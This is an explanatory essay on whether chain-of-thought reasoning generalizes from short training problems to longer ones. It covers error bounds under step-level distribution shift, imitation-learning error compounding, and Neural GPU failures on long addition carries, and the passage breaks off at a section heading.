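# When Harder Problems Push Single Reasoning Steps Outside a Model's Training Range

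## How a hard problem becomes many easy steps, and what that assumes

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, with each piece depending on the text before it. When asked to add two long numbers, it can write the sum at once or first write out its working, called a chain-of-thought. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, called this working a "scratchpad" and trained models to write out the steps of long addition, and of running small programs line by line, before giving the result. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got large models to write similar working without retraining them, by putting a few worked examples in the prompt.

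A Transformer, the network design behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers each time it writes a piece of text. A model that answers at once therefore uses about as much computation on a hard question as on an easy one. Writing out intermediate steps helps because each step gives the model another pass through the network, and because the model can refer to earlier results in the text instead of holding them internally.

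Problems differ in how many steps they need. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure of length that applies to very different tasks. It treats a problem as an initial state and a series of transformations to apply to it, and defines length as the number of state transitions. Length generalization means solving instances longer than any in training. The paper's simplest example is parity, the question of whether a string of zeros and ones has an even or an odd number of ones. A solver can read the string from left to right and track only whether the count so far is even or odd. Only the ones change this state, so the length can change while the amount of text stays the same. Anil and colleagues therefore also ran a version that kept the strings at thirty bits and varied the number of ones.

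The reduction argument assumes that one fixed operation, the step rule, solves every instance of a problem, and that larger instances only need more applications of it. A model is trained on easy instances, those within the size range for which training solutions exist, until it applies the rule reliably. A hard instance, one beyond that range, then only requires the model to apply the same rule more times. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) studies a pure form of this argument, in which training supplies single steps, never a complete solution of the target problem, and one learned step predictor solves the problem by repetition.

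Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, give a small example. A model has practised products of single digits, multiplication by 10, and addition, but has never seen a one-digit number times a two-digit number. To find 7 × 26, it works out 7 × 2 = 14, then 10 × 14 = 140, then 7 × 6 = 42, then 140 + 42 = 182. Each step is familiar, provided the model has practised additions as large as the ones it needs. For products of this size, the final sum never goes beyond 810 + 81. A product such as 7 × 26,413 needs larger additions, and if the model has practised only small ones, the argument doesn't show that it can do the larger ones. More generally, Zhang and colleagues say that chain-of-thought helps when it turns the test questions into questions distributed like those in training.

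### Why easy problems may be all there is to train on

The argument attracts interest partly because AI systems may need supervision on work that people cannot check well. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) points out that hard data is by definition difficult to label correctly. One response is to train only on easy tasks with trustworthy labels and rely on the skill carrying over to hard ones. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* lists this "easy-to-hard generalization" under scalable oversight, which seeks ways to supervise AI that still work when systems become more capable than their supervisors. The approach looks most useful where labels on hard tasks would contain systematic errors, because training on those labels rewards a model for imitating the errors. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*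 (2024) distinguishes it from "weak-to-strong" generalization, in which people supervise the hard tasks but unreliably.

Hase and colleagues measure hardness in several ways, including school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps. In their set of school mathematics problems, two or three steps count as easy and six to eleven as hard. The reduction argument directly fits hardness measured by number of steps. It fits the other measures much less well, because a college physics question is not obviously a longer sequence of the same steps used in a school question.

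Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that developers can't directly measure generalization on a task whose results nobody can evaluate. They would have to predict it from an understanding of how generalization works, or find a better way to evaluate the task. The tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues are judgements about research, which are very different from arithmetic. But arithmetic is a good place to test when the reduction argument holds, because researchers can withhold the answers to hard problems during training and check the model's answers against them afterwards.

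### Two hundred cases

Column addition is the argument's best case. At each column, the rule adds two digits and a carry. The last digit of the total goes into the answer, and the new carry is 1 if the total is 10 or more, otherwise 0. The largest possible total is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the new carry is never more than 1 and is always a valid input to the next step. Each digit has ten possible values and the carry has two, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible inputs.

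Here is the rule at work on 4,738 + 2,585. The last column gives a two-digit sum that contains the same step.

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out | Same step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 8, 5 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 1 | 18 + 15 |
| Tens | 3, 8 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 35 + 87 |
| Hundreds | 7, 5 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 1 | 76 + 58 |
| Thousands | 4, 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 49 + 23 |

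The answer is 7,323, and training on two-digit sums alone would have covered every step. The same is true for sums of any length, because two-digit sums contain all 200 cases, provided that numbers such as 07 count as two-digit numbers. (If the numbers run only from 10 to 99, the tens column never holds a zero, and the 19 cases that combine a zero with an incoming carry do not arise in the two columns.) Even the 10⁴⁰ pairs of twenty-digit numbers add no new cases. None of the 200 is rare in two-digit sums. Among the 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 00 to 99, each case with an incoming carry appears 45 times, and each case without one appears 155 times.

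Xiao and Liu (2024), in *A Theory for Length Generalization in Learning to Reason*, call the step rule the "causal function". They prove that training can determine it with certainty if it has finitely many possible inputs and the training data contains all of them. If any are missing, there is always another function that matches the rule on every input in the training data and is wrong on every missing one. A network may still learn the correct rule, because networks favour some functions over others, but the data alone cannot rule out the wrong one.

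Not every process cycles through a finite set like this. Take parity again, with a coin in place of the bits. The coin starts heads up, some people flip it and others don't, and the question is which side is up at the end. One chain-of-thought records the side after each person. Its rule has four cases (heads or tails, flip or no flip), and a short example can show them all. Another chain counts the flips and checks whether the total is even, a strategy that Anil and colleagues attribute to Wei and colleagues. Suppose the model keeps a running count and no training example has more than 20 flips. The model has then never taken the step from 20 to 21, and at the next flip it has to add one to 21, a number that no count in training reached. A run of 1,000 flips contains 980 steps that the model never took in training, even though the rule is still "add one" and every count along the way is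 correct.

Arithmetic on whole numbers is similar if the model treats each number as a single object. *Conditions for Length Generalization in Learning Reasoning Skills* (2023) gives the example of a rule that takes any two natural numbers and an operation. The rule has infinitely many possible inputs, so no training set can contain them all. Whether a process repeats its states therefore depends partly on how someone breaks it into steps.

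### What the rule needs and what the model reads

So far, each step has included only the information its rule needs, such as two digits and a carry, or the current count and a flip. This information is called the state. A model always receives the state within a larger text. The step input is everything the model reads when it takes a step: the state, how it is written, its position, and the text around it.

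The scratchpad that Nye and colleagues use for 29 + 57 shows the difference. After the ones column is added, a line reads "2 + 5 , 6 C: 1". The state is the 2, the 5 and the carry of 1. The 6 is an answer digit the model has already written, and it isn't needed to add the tens column. The original problem and the line for the first column appear above this line. With eight-digit numbers, the line is longer, the finished part of the answer can reach seven digits, and more old working appears above the current line.

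The distance between digits also changes with the length of the numbers. In the problem as first written, the two digits in the same column are three places apart when the numbers have two digits each, and nine places apart when they have eight. The model has to find the right pair before it can add them. Xiao and Liu therefore divide each chain-of-thought step into three jobs: finding the next elements, applying the rule to them, and putting the result back into the sequence. The list of 200 cases covers only the second job.

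*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, finds the same division inside the network. In the setting it analyzes, one part of the model learns the rule and is largely unaffected by the length of the input, because the rule is the same wherever its inputs appear. Attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer weighs the pieces of text it has read, picks out the relevant text. As the chain grows, there is more text to weigh, and attention has to stay on the relevant clauses while the other text dilutes it.

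The input to each step also includes labels, even ones that look harmless. When Anil and colleagues put the coin problem into words, they numbered the people backwards, so that an example with four people ran from (4) to (1). One of their sample prompts has four such examples followed by a question with six people. The model must start with the person labelled (6), a label that appears in none of the examples. The unfamiliar label may affect how the model handles that step, even though the rule doesn't depend on labels.

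Taken literally, the reduction argument fails even for addition. The problem itself is part of what the model reads at each step, so no step input from a four-digit sum ever occurred in training on two-digit sums. The argument needs only the weaker assumption that the differences between old and new step inputs don't affect what the model does. A model can learn to ignore these differences from training data that varies in the same ways, or it can ignore them because of its design or by luck. Training's coverage of the step inputs that hard instances produce is therefore a matter of degree. Counting states can badly overstate this coverage, since a model can see all 200 cases and still fail on three-digit sums.

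### Three ways for a long chain to go wrong

Small errors can add up over a long chain of steps, so a wrong final answer does not show that the model met anything unfamiliar. As *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) sets out, a model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects itself will complete t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. At p = 0.99 and t = 100, that is about 37%. Under these assumptions, the hundredth step is no harder than the first, and the way to improve the result is to make each step more accurate.

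A model's mistakes can also make further errors more likely, because the wrong text becomes part of what it reads next. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. To separate it from errors that simply carry forward a wrong number, they score each step on whether it updates the previous state correctly, even if that state was already wrong. Imitation learning, in which a machine learns from an expert's recorded behaviour, has a similar, older problem. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) traces "error compounding" to states that the learner never visited during training, where it does not know what the expert would do.

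Neither explanation applies to the counter that passes 20, where the model may have made no mistake. Its current state can be correct, meaning one that arises when every earlier step was right (Liang and colleagues call this an "oracle state"), and still lie outside the range it was trained on. The same can happen when a familiar state appears in a new context, as with a digit pair in a longer number. Both are cases of step-level distribution shift, in which the step inputs on hard instances differ from those in training while the step rule stays the same. Greater accuracy on the training steps may not help, because the model can already be perfect on those. Liang and colleagues treat this shift separately from the drift that a model's own output causes, and the two enter differently into any bound on the final error.

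An experimenter can separate the causes by giving the model correct earlier steps and asking only for the next one. Sinha and colleagues run a version of this test, "healing" the history by removing every error from it. If the error rate is constant, accuracy at step 200 should then equal accuracy at step 1. Self-conditioning cannot lower it, since the history contains no mistakes for the model to react to. If accuracy still falls, something about the correct input is responsible, but the test does not identify what. A long history may be harder to search even for a model trained on equally long ones, so calling the fall a distribution shift also requires knowing what the training text looked like.

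## Error bounds for a chain of steps, with and without a shift in step inputs

If a chain-of-thought contains a mistake, it contains a first mistake. Everything the model wrote before that point was right, so it was reading a correct state when it went wrong. A chain can therefore fail only if some step fails on a correct state, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the separate chances:

P(some step goes wrong) ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T

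Here T is the number of steps, and eᵢ is the chance that the model gets step i wrong when all the text before it is correct. The errors don't have to be independent, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances. It also doesn't matter what the model does after its first mistake, since the argument already counts the whole chain as lost. Fifty steps with an error rate of 0.1% each fail at most 5% of the time. (If the errors are independent, the figure is 4.9%.)

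This sum uses the error rates on the correct states of the hard problem. A developer who trains on easy problems can measure only the error rates on easy ones, and step-level distribution shift can make the two sets of rates differ.

### From step losses to a final loss

Liang and colleagues turn the first-mistake argument into a theorem about language models. Their model reads a window of tokens, which are small pieces of text. At each step it writes k new tokens, adds them to the end of the window and drops the oldest k. After T steps, the last k tokens are the answer. The training set has n examples of each step, each pairing a correct window with the right next k tokens. The examples are independent and can come from different problems.

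The theorem concerns loss, not error rate. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, up to a maximum of B. The loss on a step is the average over its k tokens, and the risk is the expected loss over a whole distribution of problems. Let Dᵢ be the distribution of correct states, with their right outputs, at step i of the target problem, and let R(Dᵢ) be the model's risk there. Theorem 1 is then:

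final risk ≤ (B·k / log 2) × [R(D₁) + R(D₂) + … + R(D_T)]

The factor in front comes from converting losses into probabilities of mistakes and back. The model always writes its most probable token. If that token is wrong, the right one had a probability of at most one half, so the loss on it is at least log 2, and the loss on the whole step is at least (log 2)/k. A step with risk R therefore contains a mistake with probability at most kR/log 2. The first-mistake argument adds up these probabilities, and the final loss after a mistake is at most B.

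The factor doesn't depend on T, but the sum usually grows with it. For some tasks, the actual error also grows with T. Liang and colleagues construct one in which a wrong step writes a 1 that every later step copies. If each step errs independently with probability p, the final answer is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ, which is between Tp/2 and Tp when Tp is at most 1.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose the cap on the loss corresponds to a probability of 1%, so B is about 4.6, and each step is ten tokens long. The factor is then about 66. With fifty steps and a risk of 0.001 each, the bound on the final loss is 3.3, when that loss cannot exceed 4.6 in any case.

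Theorem 1 uses true risks, but a developer sees only the average loss on the training examples. An average over n examples typically differs from the true value by an amount of order 1/√n, and the errors from T steps could add up to T/√n. Because one predictor handles every step, Liang and colleagues can pool all nT examples. The pooled average is off by about 1/√(nT), and multiplying by T to recover the sum gives √(T/n). With 100 steps and 10,000 examples of each, the total is 0.1 with pooling and 1 without it, ignoring constants. This improvement assumes that every extra step comes with n extra examples. If a developer has only N examples in total, the error is T/√N, which grows in proportion to T.

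They also construct a parity task in which a learner that picks the predictor with the lowest training loss can't do better than order √(T/n) when T is no larger than n. The bound therefore has the right rate in the worst case, but its numerical value is rarely usable. In the Transformer version, the number of trainable parameters is under the square root, so with millions of parameters and a few thousand examples, the term would almost certainly exceed the largest possible loss.

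### Adding a shift

In Theorem 1 only the combination of steps is new. The steps themselves follow the same distributions in training and in the target problem. Corollary 4 drops that assumption. Let Qᵢ be the distribution that supplies the training examples for step i, and define

disc(Dᵢ, Qᵢ) = the largest value of |R(Dᵢ) − R(Qᵢ)| over every predictor in the model class

The model class is the set of all predictors that training could have chosen, such as every setting of a network's weights. By definition, no predictor's risk on the target steps can exceed its risk on the training steps by more than this discrepancy. The bound therefore gains one extra term per step. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples, the final risk is at most B·k/log 2 times the sum of these four terms:

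| Term | Meaning | Effect of more training data of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Σ R̂ᵢ | The model's average training loss on each step, added over the steps | Depends on how well the model fits |
| 2T × Rademacher complexity | How well members of the model class can fit random noise on the training examples | Shrinks |
| 3B·√(2T·log(4/δ)/n) | Allowance for an unlucky sample | Shrinks |
| Σ disc(Dᵢ, Qᵢ) | The worst gap between target and training risk on each step, added over the steps | None |

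The last row is the relevant one for learning from easy problems. Collecting more easy examples will not reduce the discrepancies. Only changing what the examples contain, or how the model writes its solution, can reduce them, and some solution formats bring the shift to zero.

The coin-flip counting model from the previous section was never trained on a count above 20. Its class contains predictors that count perfectly up to 21 and output nonsense afterwards. Such a predictor has almost no training risk and nearly the maximum risk on later steps, so the discrepancy there is close to B. A far smaller discrepancy would already make the bound useless, because once the discrepancies add up to (log 2)/k, the factor in front multiplies them to B, the largest possible loss. For steps of ten tokens, a total of just 0.07 is enough.

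The discrepancy has the advantage of ignoring differences that no predictor in the class responds to. If training never included a person labelled (6), but every predictor in the class disregards labels, the new label adds nothing to the discrepancy. Requiring that no predictor respond to the differences is a precise form of the weaker assumption in the previous section, that the differences between old and new step inputs don't affect what the model does. It is a stricter requirement because it covers every model that training could have produced, while the reduction argument needs the assumption to hold only for the model that training did produce.

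Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, introduced a closely related distance that compares pairs of predictors with each other, whereas Corollary 4 compares one predictor with the right answers. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that this distance can therefore be estimated from unlabelled inputs, although finding the worst pair can be computationally hard. Even without labels, estimating it for hard problems that lack reliable solutions requires correct states from those problems as inputs, and producing those states means carrying out all the earlier steps correctly.

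Corollary 4 doesn't describe how the model's own text drifts after a mistake. Both Dᵢ and Qᵢ contain only correct states, so after a mistake the model may be reading text found in neither. The bound still holds because the first-mistake argument counts the full loss as soon as a mistake occurs. As a result, the bound is no lower for a model that notices and repairs its mistakes, and it treats a single mistake the same as one that starts a long run of errors through self-conditioning. Liang and colleagues also leave out reinforcement learning and methods that search over several attempts.

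### The ratio form

Another bound compares how often each step input arises. Suppose that no input is more than C times as likely on hard problems as in training. Every input that the model gets wrong adds its training probability to the training error and its hard-problem probability to the error on hard problems. The second is never more than C times the first, so

error on hard inputs ≤ C × error on training inputs

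If C is 1, there is no shift. If hard problems produce an input that never occurs in training, C is infinite and the bound places no limit on the error.

The shift in step inputs can be mild, as it is in column addition. Among all pairs of numbers from 00 to 99, each combination of two digits and an incoming carry accounts for 45 of the 20,000 column steps. In a long sum of random digits, a carry arrives about half the time after the first few columns, so each of the 200 combinations of two digits with or without a carry accounts for about one step in 200. The combinations with a carry therefore become about 2.2 times as common, and no combination increases by more. If a model's behaviour depends only on the two digits and the carry, and it errs on 0.1% of the steps in two-digit sums, it errs on at most about 0.22% of the steps in any column of a random sum, however long. But for the coin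 counter, C is infinite as soon as the count passes its training range.

Inputs that appear in training, but only rarely, fall between these extremes. Suppose an input appears once in a million training steps and once in a hundred steps of hard problems, so that C is 10,000. A model that fails only on this input has a training error of one in a million, which no ordinary test would detect, but an error of 1% per step on hard problems.

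*Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022), a theoretical study of a curve-fitting method, describes a limit on the largest ratio as stringent and also considers a weaker condition, which limits the average of the squared ratio over the training inputs. If that average is V², the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the error on hard inputs by √(V² × training error). In the one-in-a-million example, V² is about 101 and the bound is roughly 1%, which is the true error. The weaker condition allows large ratios on rare inputs, but it also gives no useful bound when training lacks an input altogether.

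The ratio and the discrepancy can lead to different conclusions. The unfamiliar label (6) makes the ratio infinite even if no predictor uses labels. A model with exactly zero training error has zero error on hard inputs for any finite C, but the discrepancy can still be large because it depends on the worst predictor in the class.

A large shift makes failure possible, but neither measure can show that a particular model fails. Two networks from the same class, trained on the same data, could both learn to count to 21 without error, after which one goes on to 22 and 23 while the other writes 21 again at every later flip. They share a class and training data, so the discrepancies and the ratio are identical for both. Finding out which network training produced requires either testing it on the new inputs or knowing something about which solutions training tends to produce.

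### Five unfamiliar steps out of fifty

A few unfamiliar steps can make a long chain much more likely to fail while barely changing the average accuracy per step. Fifty independent steps at 99.9% accuracy all succeed about 95% of the time. If five of them start from unfamiliar states and accuracy on each of those five falls to 80%, the chance that all fifty succeed is 0.999⁴⁵ × 0.8⁵, or about 31%, although average accuracy per step is still about 98%.

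Raising that average to the fiftieth power gives a similar forecast, since 0.979⁵⁰ is about 35%, but the average doesn't show which steps to improve. Making the 45 familiar steps perfect would raise the success rate only from 31% to 33%. Bringing the five unfamiliar ones up to 99.9% would restore it to 95%. More practice on the familiar steps would therefore help very little here, even though they make up nine tenths of the chain.

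The 31% success rate assumes that steps fail independently. If the five weak steps always failed together, on the same fifth of the problems, about 76% of the chains would succeed. The first-mistake bound holds in both cases but is uninformative, because the step error rates add up to 45 × 0.001 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.045 and a failure rate can't exceed 1.

### When the learner causes the shift

In imitation learning, the shift comes from the learner's own mistakes, which take it to states that the expert never visited. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that, because of this shift, a learner that errs with probability ε on the states the expert visits can have an expected number of mistakes as high as T²ε over T steps.

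Ross and Bagnell's T²ε bound is consistent with the first-mistake bound, which grows only in proportion to T, because their bound limits the expected number of mistakes rather than the chance that a chain fails. With 50 steps and an error rate of 0.1% per step, the chance of any mistake is at most 5%. A first mistake could be followed by errors at every remaining step, so the expected number of mistakes is at most 5% of 50, or 2.5, which equals T²ε.

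*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which this quadratic growth occurs. His formula matches a running parity, where one error inverts every later answer until another error flips them back. For the same 50 steps, it gives an average of 1.2 wrong answers, compared with 0.05 if each error affected only its own step.

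Their remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner runs on its own, the expert supplies the right action for every state the learner reached, and these examples join the training set for the next round. Training then includes the states that the learner's own mistakes produce. The extra loss falls to about uTε, where ε is now the error rate on states the learner visits and u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T.

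DAgger helps much less when the correct states themselves shift, as they do for the coin counter. Further rounds on runs of up to 20 flips would correct the counter's slips but would not teach it the steps beyond 20. Rounds on longer runs would teach it those steps, but an expert would have to supply the right steps on hard instances.

### Chain length and the amount of training data

Some results on learning from chains of thought seem to promise that length hardly matters. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, study a generator that applies the same next-token function T times and learns from complete worked chains. They ask how many training chains it takes to get the final answer right on all but a fraction ε of problems, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the generator comes from a finite class F, this many are enough:

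(2/ε) × (log |F| + log(1/δ))

The formula doesn't depend on T, the number of steps in a chain. For a class of one million generators, with ε and δ both at 1%, it gives about 3,700 chains, whether each chain has ten steps or ten thousand. This is because each generator determines one complete way of solving problems, so a million generators give at most a million candidates for the data to rule out, however long the chains are.

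For infinite classes, Joshi and colleagues use the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which members of the class can produce every possible pattern of zeros and ones. The number of chains needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension times log T. If the learner sees only questions and answers, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to T itself, and Joshi and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for some classes. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) removes the dependence on T for classes of finite VC dimension when the learner sees complete chains. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proves a counterpart for learners that receive problems one at a time.

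For these guarantees, Joshi and colleagues assume that some generator in the class is exactly right, that training and test chains all have the same length T, and that training and test problems come from the same distribution. The correct step inputs therefore have the same distribution in training and testing, so every discrepancy in Corollary 4 is zero. A learner can master thousand-step chains from a modest number of thousand-step examples, but the guarantees don't extend from short chains to long ones, so they don't cover a learner that has seen only ten-step chains.

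### Training on short chains and testing on long ones

Liang and colleagues also ran experiments on this last case. In their Atom-Task, a model applies a list of operations to a string of Greek letters. The five possible operations are reversing the string, swapping letters in fixed pairs, doubling each letter, removing consecutive repeats, and moving the first letter to the end. At each step the model writes the operations still to do, the current string and the result. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, on about 5,000 steps in each condition and tested it on 500 new problems of each length. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three training runs.

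| Training chains | Writes its steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Three steps | Yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Three and five steps | Yes | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Three steps | No | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |

Writing out the steps helps a great deal, and a model trained on three-step chains solves 79% of nine-step problems. But accuracy falls faster as chains get longer than it would if the error rate per step were constant. At the step accuracy implied by its three-step score, this model would solve 98% of nine-step problems. By the same calculation, the model trained on single steps would solve 77%, but it solves 22%.

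A change in step inputs could plausibly explain the decline. The first line of a nine-step problem lists nine operations, while the three-step training problems never listed more than three. Doubling can also make the strings longer than those in training. Adding five-step chains raised nine-step accuracy from 79% to 90% with the same total number of training steps, which suggests that the kind of steps mattered as well as their number. But the models' inputs included their own earlier output, so some of the decline could come from earlier mistakes. Liang and colleagues didn't measure accuracy on correct states, which would separate the two causes.

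Training on all of the three-step examples instead of a tenth of them also raised accuracy on seven-step problems, from 59% to 89%. This is consistent with the estimation term, and it shows that a real model can improve on longer chains even when the bound includes a fixed discrepancy.

Liang and colleagues also tested models that wrote only part of the state at each step. Each training set left one operation out of all the longer chains and showed it only in single-step examples. With the full state written at every step, models solved on average 96.9% of three-step problems and 85.4% of seven-step ones. Removing the remaining operations and the input string from each line lowered accuracy only slightly on three-step problems, to 95.6%, but reduced it to 67.6% on seven-step ones. The individual results are noisy, with a standard deviation of 20 points across runs for one of the operations,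 but the average drop is much larger than its own spread. The theory requires each state to contain everything the next step needs. The model could still look back at the original list and work out where it was, so the ablation probably made the state harder to find without removing it entirely.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports that, on another controlled task, models trained only on problems with one fixed number of transformations did well on that number but failed on others. Atom-Task shows that such failure isn't inevitable, at least for a pretrained model that writes its remaining work into every line.

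The evidence from ordinary mathematics is weaker. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 30,000 problems from MetaMathQA, a collection of worked mathematics problems, and tested them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Llama2-7B scored 39% with written steps and 8% without them, while Qwen2.5-3B scored 79% and 19%. When the researchers chose training problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer, accuracy never fell by more than three points. They describe this as a shift within one family of problems. They didn't calculate the discrepancy for any step, and a word problem on an unfamiliar topic can still call for the same small additions and multiplications.

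## Long carries in addition

Adding a column of two digits involves only 200 possible cases if the solver knows the incoming carry. A model that writes the answer directly, from left to right, starts with the digit that depends on every column to its right. It has to work out the carry from the digits of the problem, sometimes from columns far to the right. For example, 2,718 + 7,282 is 10,000, but 2,717 + 7,282 is 9,999, so changing one digit in the ones column changes every digit of the answer.

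This happens because the digits in each of the other three columns add up to 9. A column whose digits add up to 10 or more always produces a carry, and one whose digits add up to 8 or less never does. If the digits add up to exactly 9, the column passes on any carry it receives. A run of such columns forms a carry chain, and a single carry can travel its whole length.

### How rare long carries are

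In decimal addition, a column passes a carry on when its two digits add up to 9. Ten of the 100 possible digit pairs do, so a carry in a random sum gets through k further columns with probability 10⁻ᵏ. In binary, a column passes a carry on when exactly one of its two bits is 1. This is true of two of the four possible pairs, so the probability is 2⁻ᵏ.

Carries can start in more places in longer numbers, but the longest chain, which is the hardest carry in the sum, grows very slowly. *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants* (Izsak and Pippenger, 2008) cites Donald Knuth's result that the longest chain in a random n-bit sum averages about log₂ n − 0.67 columns, counting the column where the carry starts. That is a little under 4 columns for 20-bit numbers and about 10 for 2,000-bit numbers.

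### The Neural GPU

Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, introduced a network whose amount of computation grows with the length of its input. It stores the problem as a grid of numbers, with one location for each input symbol. Each layer updates every location using the numbers there and at nearby locations. The network applies the same two layers once per input symbol, then produces all the answer digits at once. Two 20-bit numbers and a plus sign make 41 symbols, so the network applies the layers 41 times to add them, compared with 4,001 times for two 2,000-bit numbers.

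This resembles the reduction argument in that a harder problem gets more rounds of the same operation, but here the rounds happen inside the network. The network writes nothing between rounds, and its training specifies only the final answer. The grid holds ordinary real numbers, so nothing forces the network to store a carry as exactly 0 or 1, or to store it the same way after thirty columns as after three.

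Kaiser and Sutskever trained models on numbers of up to 20 bits and found no errors on random sums of up to 2,000 bits. They reported the best of 729 training runs, of which usually only a few worked at 2,000 bits. Random sums rarely test long carries, even though the result looked like nearly perfect length generalization. By Knuth's formula, only about one random 2,000-bit sum in 1,000 contains a carry chain of 20 or more columns.

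Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, tested addition with long carries. Their models solved more than 99% of random additions far longer than those in training, even though one wrong digit in a 100-digit answer counted as a failure. But on sums with long carries, the binary models typically failed once a carry had to travel more than about 20 places, and most decimal models became unreliable beyond 6 places.

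These limits are very different as lengths but almost identical as probabilities:

- **Binary:** 2⁻²⁰ = 1 in 1,048,576
- **Decimal:** 10⁻⁶ = 1 in 1,000,000

Length alone could explain the 20-place limit in binary, because the training numbers were also 20 places long. But it can't explain the decimal limit, because a seven-place carry fits easily in a 20-digit number. The models seem to have learned to handle carries up to about the length that appeared in their random training data.

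Random tests rarely reveal this failure. In a random 100-digit decimal sum, the chance that some carry passes through six or more further columns is about 1 in 24,000. A model that got all of those sums wrong and all others right would score 99.996%. Price and colleagues allowed a 1% error rate, which is more than 200 times that model's error rate.

They also added hard examples with long carries to the training data. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry could travel further than 20 places. The resulting model usually got carries of length 20 right but not carries of length 30.

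In the ratio bound from the previous section, the hard examples lowered a very large ratio for carries short enough to appear in training, but the ratio stayed infinite for longer carries. A network that passed the carry from column to column as the same signal each time would not have had to learn anything new for length 30. Perhaps the network detected the source of the carry only within a limited distance, or perhaps the signal changed as it travelled. Price and colleagues didn't determine which.

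### Same training, different limits

Price and colleagues trained a decimal addition model with 1,121 random seeds, which set the network's initial weights and the order of its training data. They recorded the carry length at which each model's error rate passed 50%. For 94% of the models, this threshold was between 7 and 9 digits. Nearly all the others, 5.5% of the total, reached at least 33 digits. About 1% of all the models reached 52, and the best reached 112.

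Almost no models had thresholds between 9 and 33, which suggests that training produced two kinds of solution. The rarer kind was much better but still had a limit. From a rough extrapolation, the researchers estimate that it would take 200 million training runs to find a model that could carry across 1,000 digits.

As the previous section noted, two networks can share a model class and training data and still behave differently on new inputs. Here the difference is between 7 digits and 112, and random tests could hardly detect it because a carry passes through nine or more further columns in only about one random 100-digit sum in 24 million.

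Averaging the outputs of several models wouldn't fix the errors on long carries either. Price and colleagues found that all of their models, which were trained to multiply, consistently failed on long carries. The models also often failed on single-digit numbers with long strings of leading zeros, and one model got 38 of the 100 possible pairs wrong. Averaging could remove those errors, because different models failed on different pairs.

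### Building tests around the rare state

To test whether a model can handle long carries, a tester has to choose the carry length first and then fill in digits that produce it. Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, did this with masked diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and can fill in its positions in any order. These models normally fill in whichever position they are most confident about. Kim and No trained small two-layer networks on 20,000 random sums of 32-digit numbers, then tested the networks on other random sums and on sums with runs of columns that add up to 9.

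A network trained by one method solved 99.9% of the random sums but only 2.6% of those with a run of at least 28 columns. A random 32-digit sum contains such a run with a probability of less than 10⁻²⁷, so random tests would almost certainly have missed the failure. Kim and No explain that a model can score this well without tracking carries properly, because a rule that uses only the w columns to the right finds the correct carry unless each of those columns adds up to 9, which happens with probability 10⁻ʷ.

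The column just above the run also matters. A network trained by another method sometimes filled in that column's answer digit before any digit in the run below it. It then used an incoming carry of 1 if the column's digits added to 10 or more, and 0 if they added to 8 or less. These digits determine the carry out of the column but give no information about the carry into it. In 751 such cases, the network was right all 441 times this carry matched the true one and wrong the other 310 times. A test that included only matching cases would have found no errors among these predictions, however long its chains were.

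Long carries aren't a rare state for every model. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open language model, on sums of two, four and six digits. Sums with a carry through every column were the easiest group, with accuracies of 96.8% to 100%. The hardest group, at 65.6% to 73.8%, had digits that suggested carries without forming a long chain. Dalton also searched the public data from the later stages of the model's training for the 98 distinct four-digit test equations and found only one, 9999 + 1 = 10000. That match can't account for the whole result, but it shows why testers need to know what the training data contained, since the most obvious hard case may have appeared in it.

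### Writing the lowest digit first

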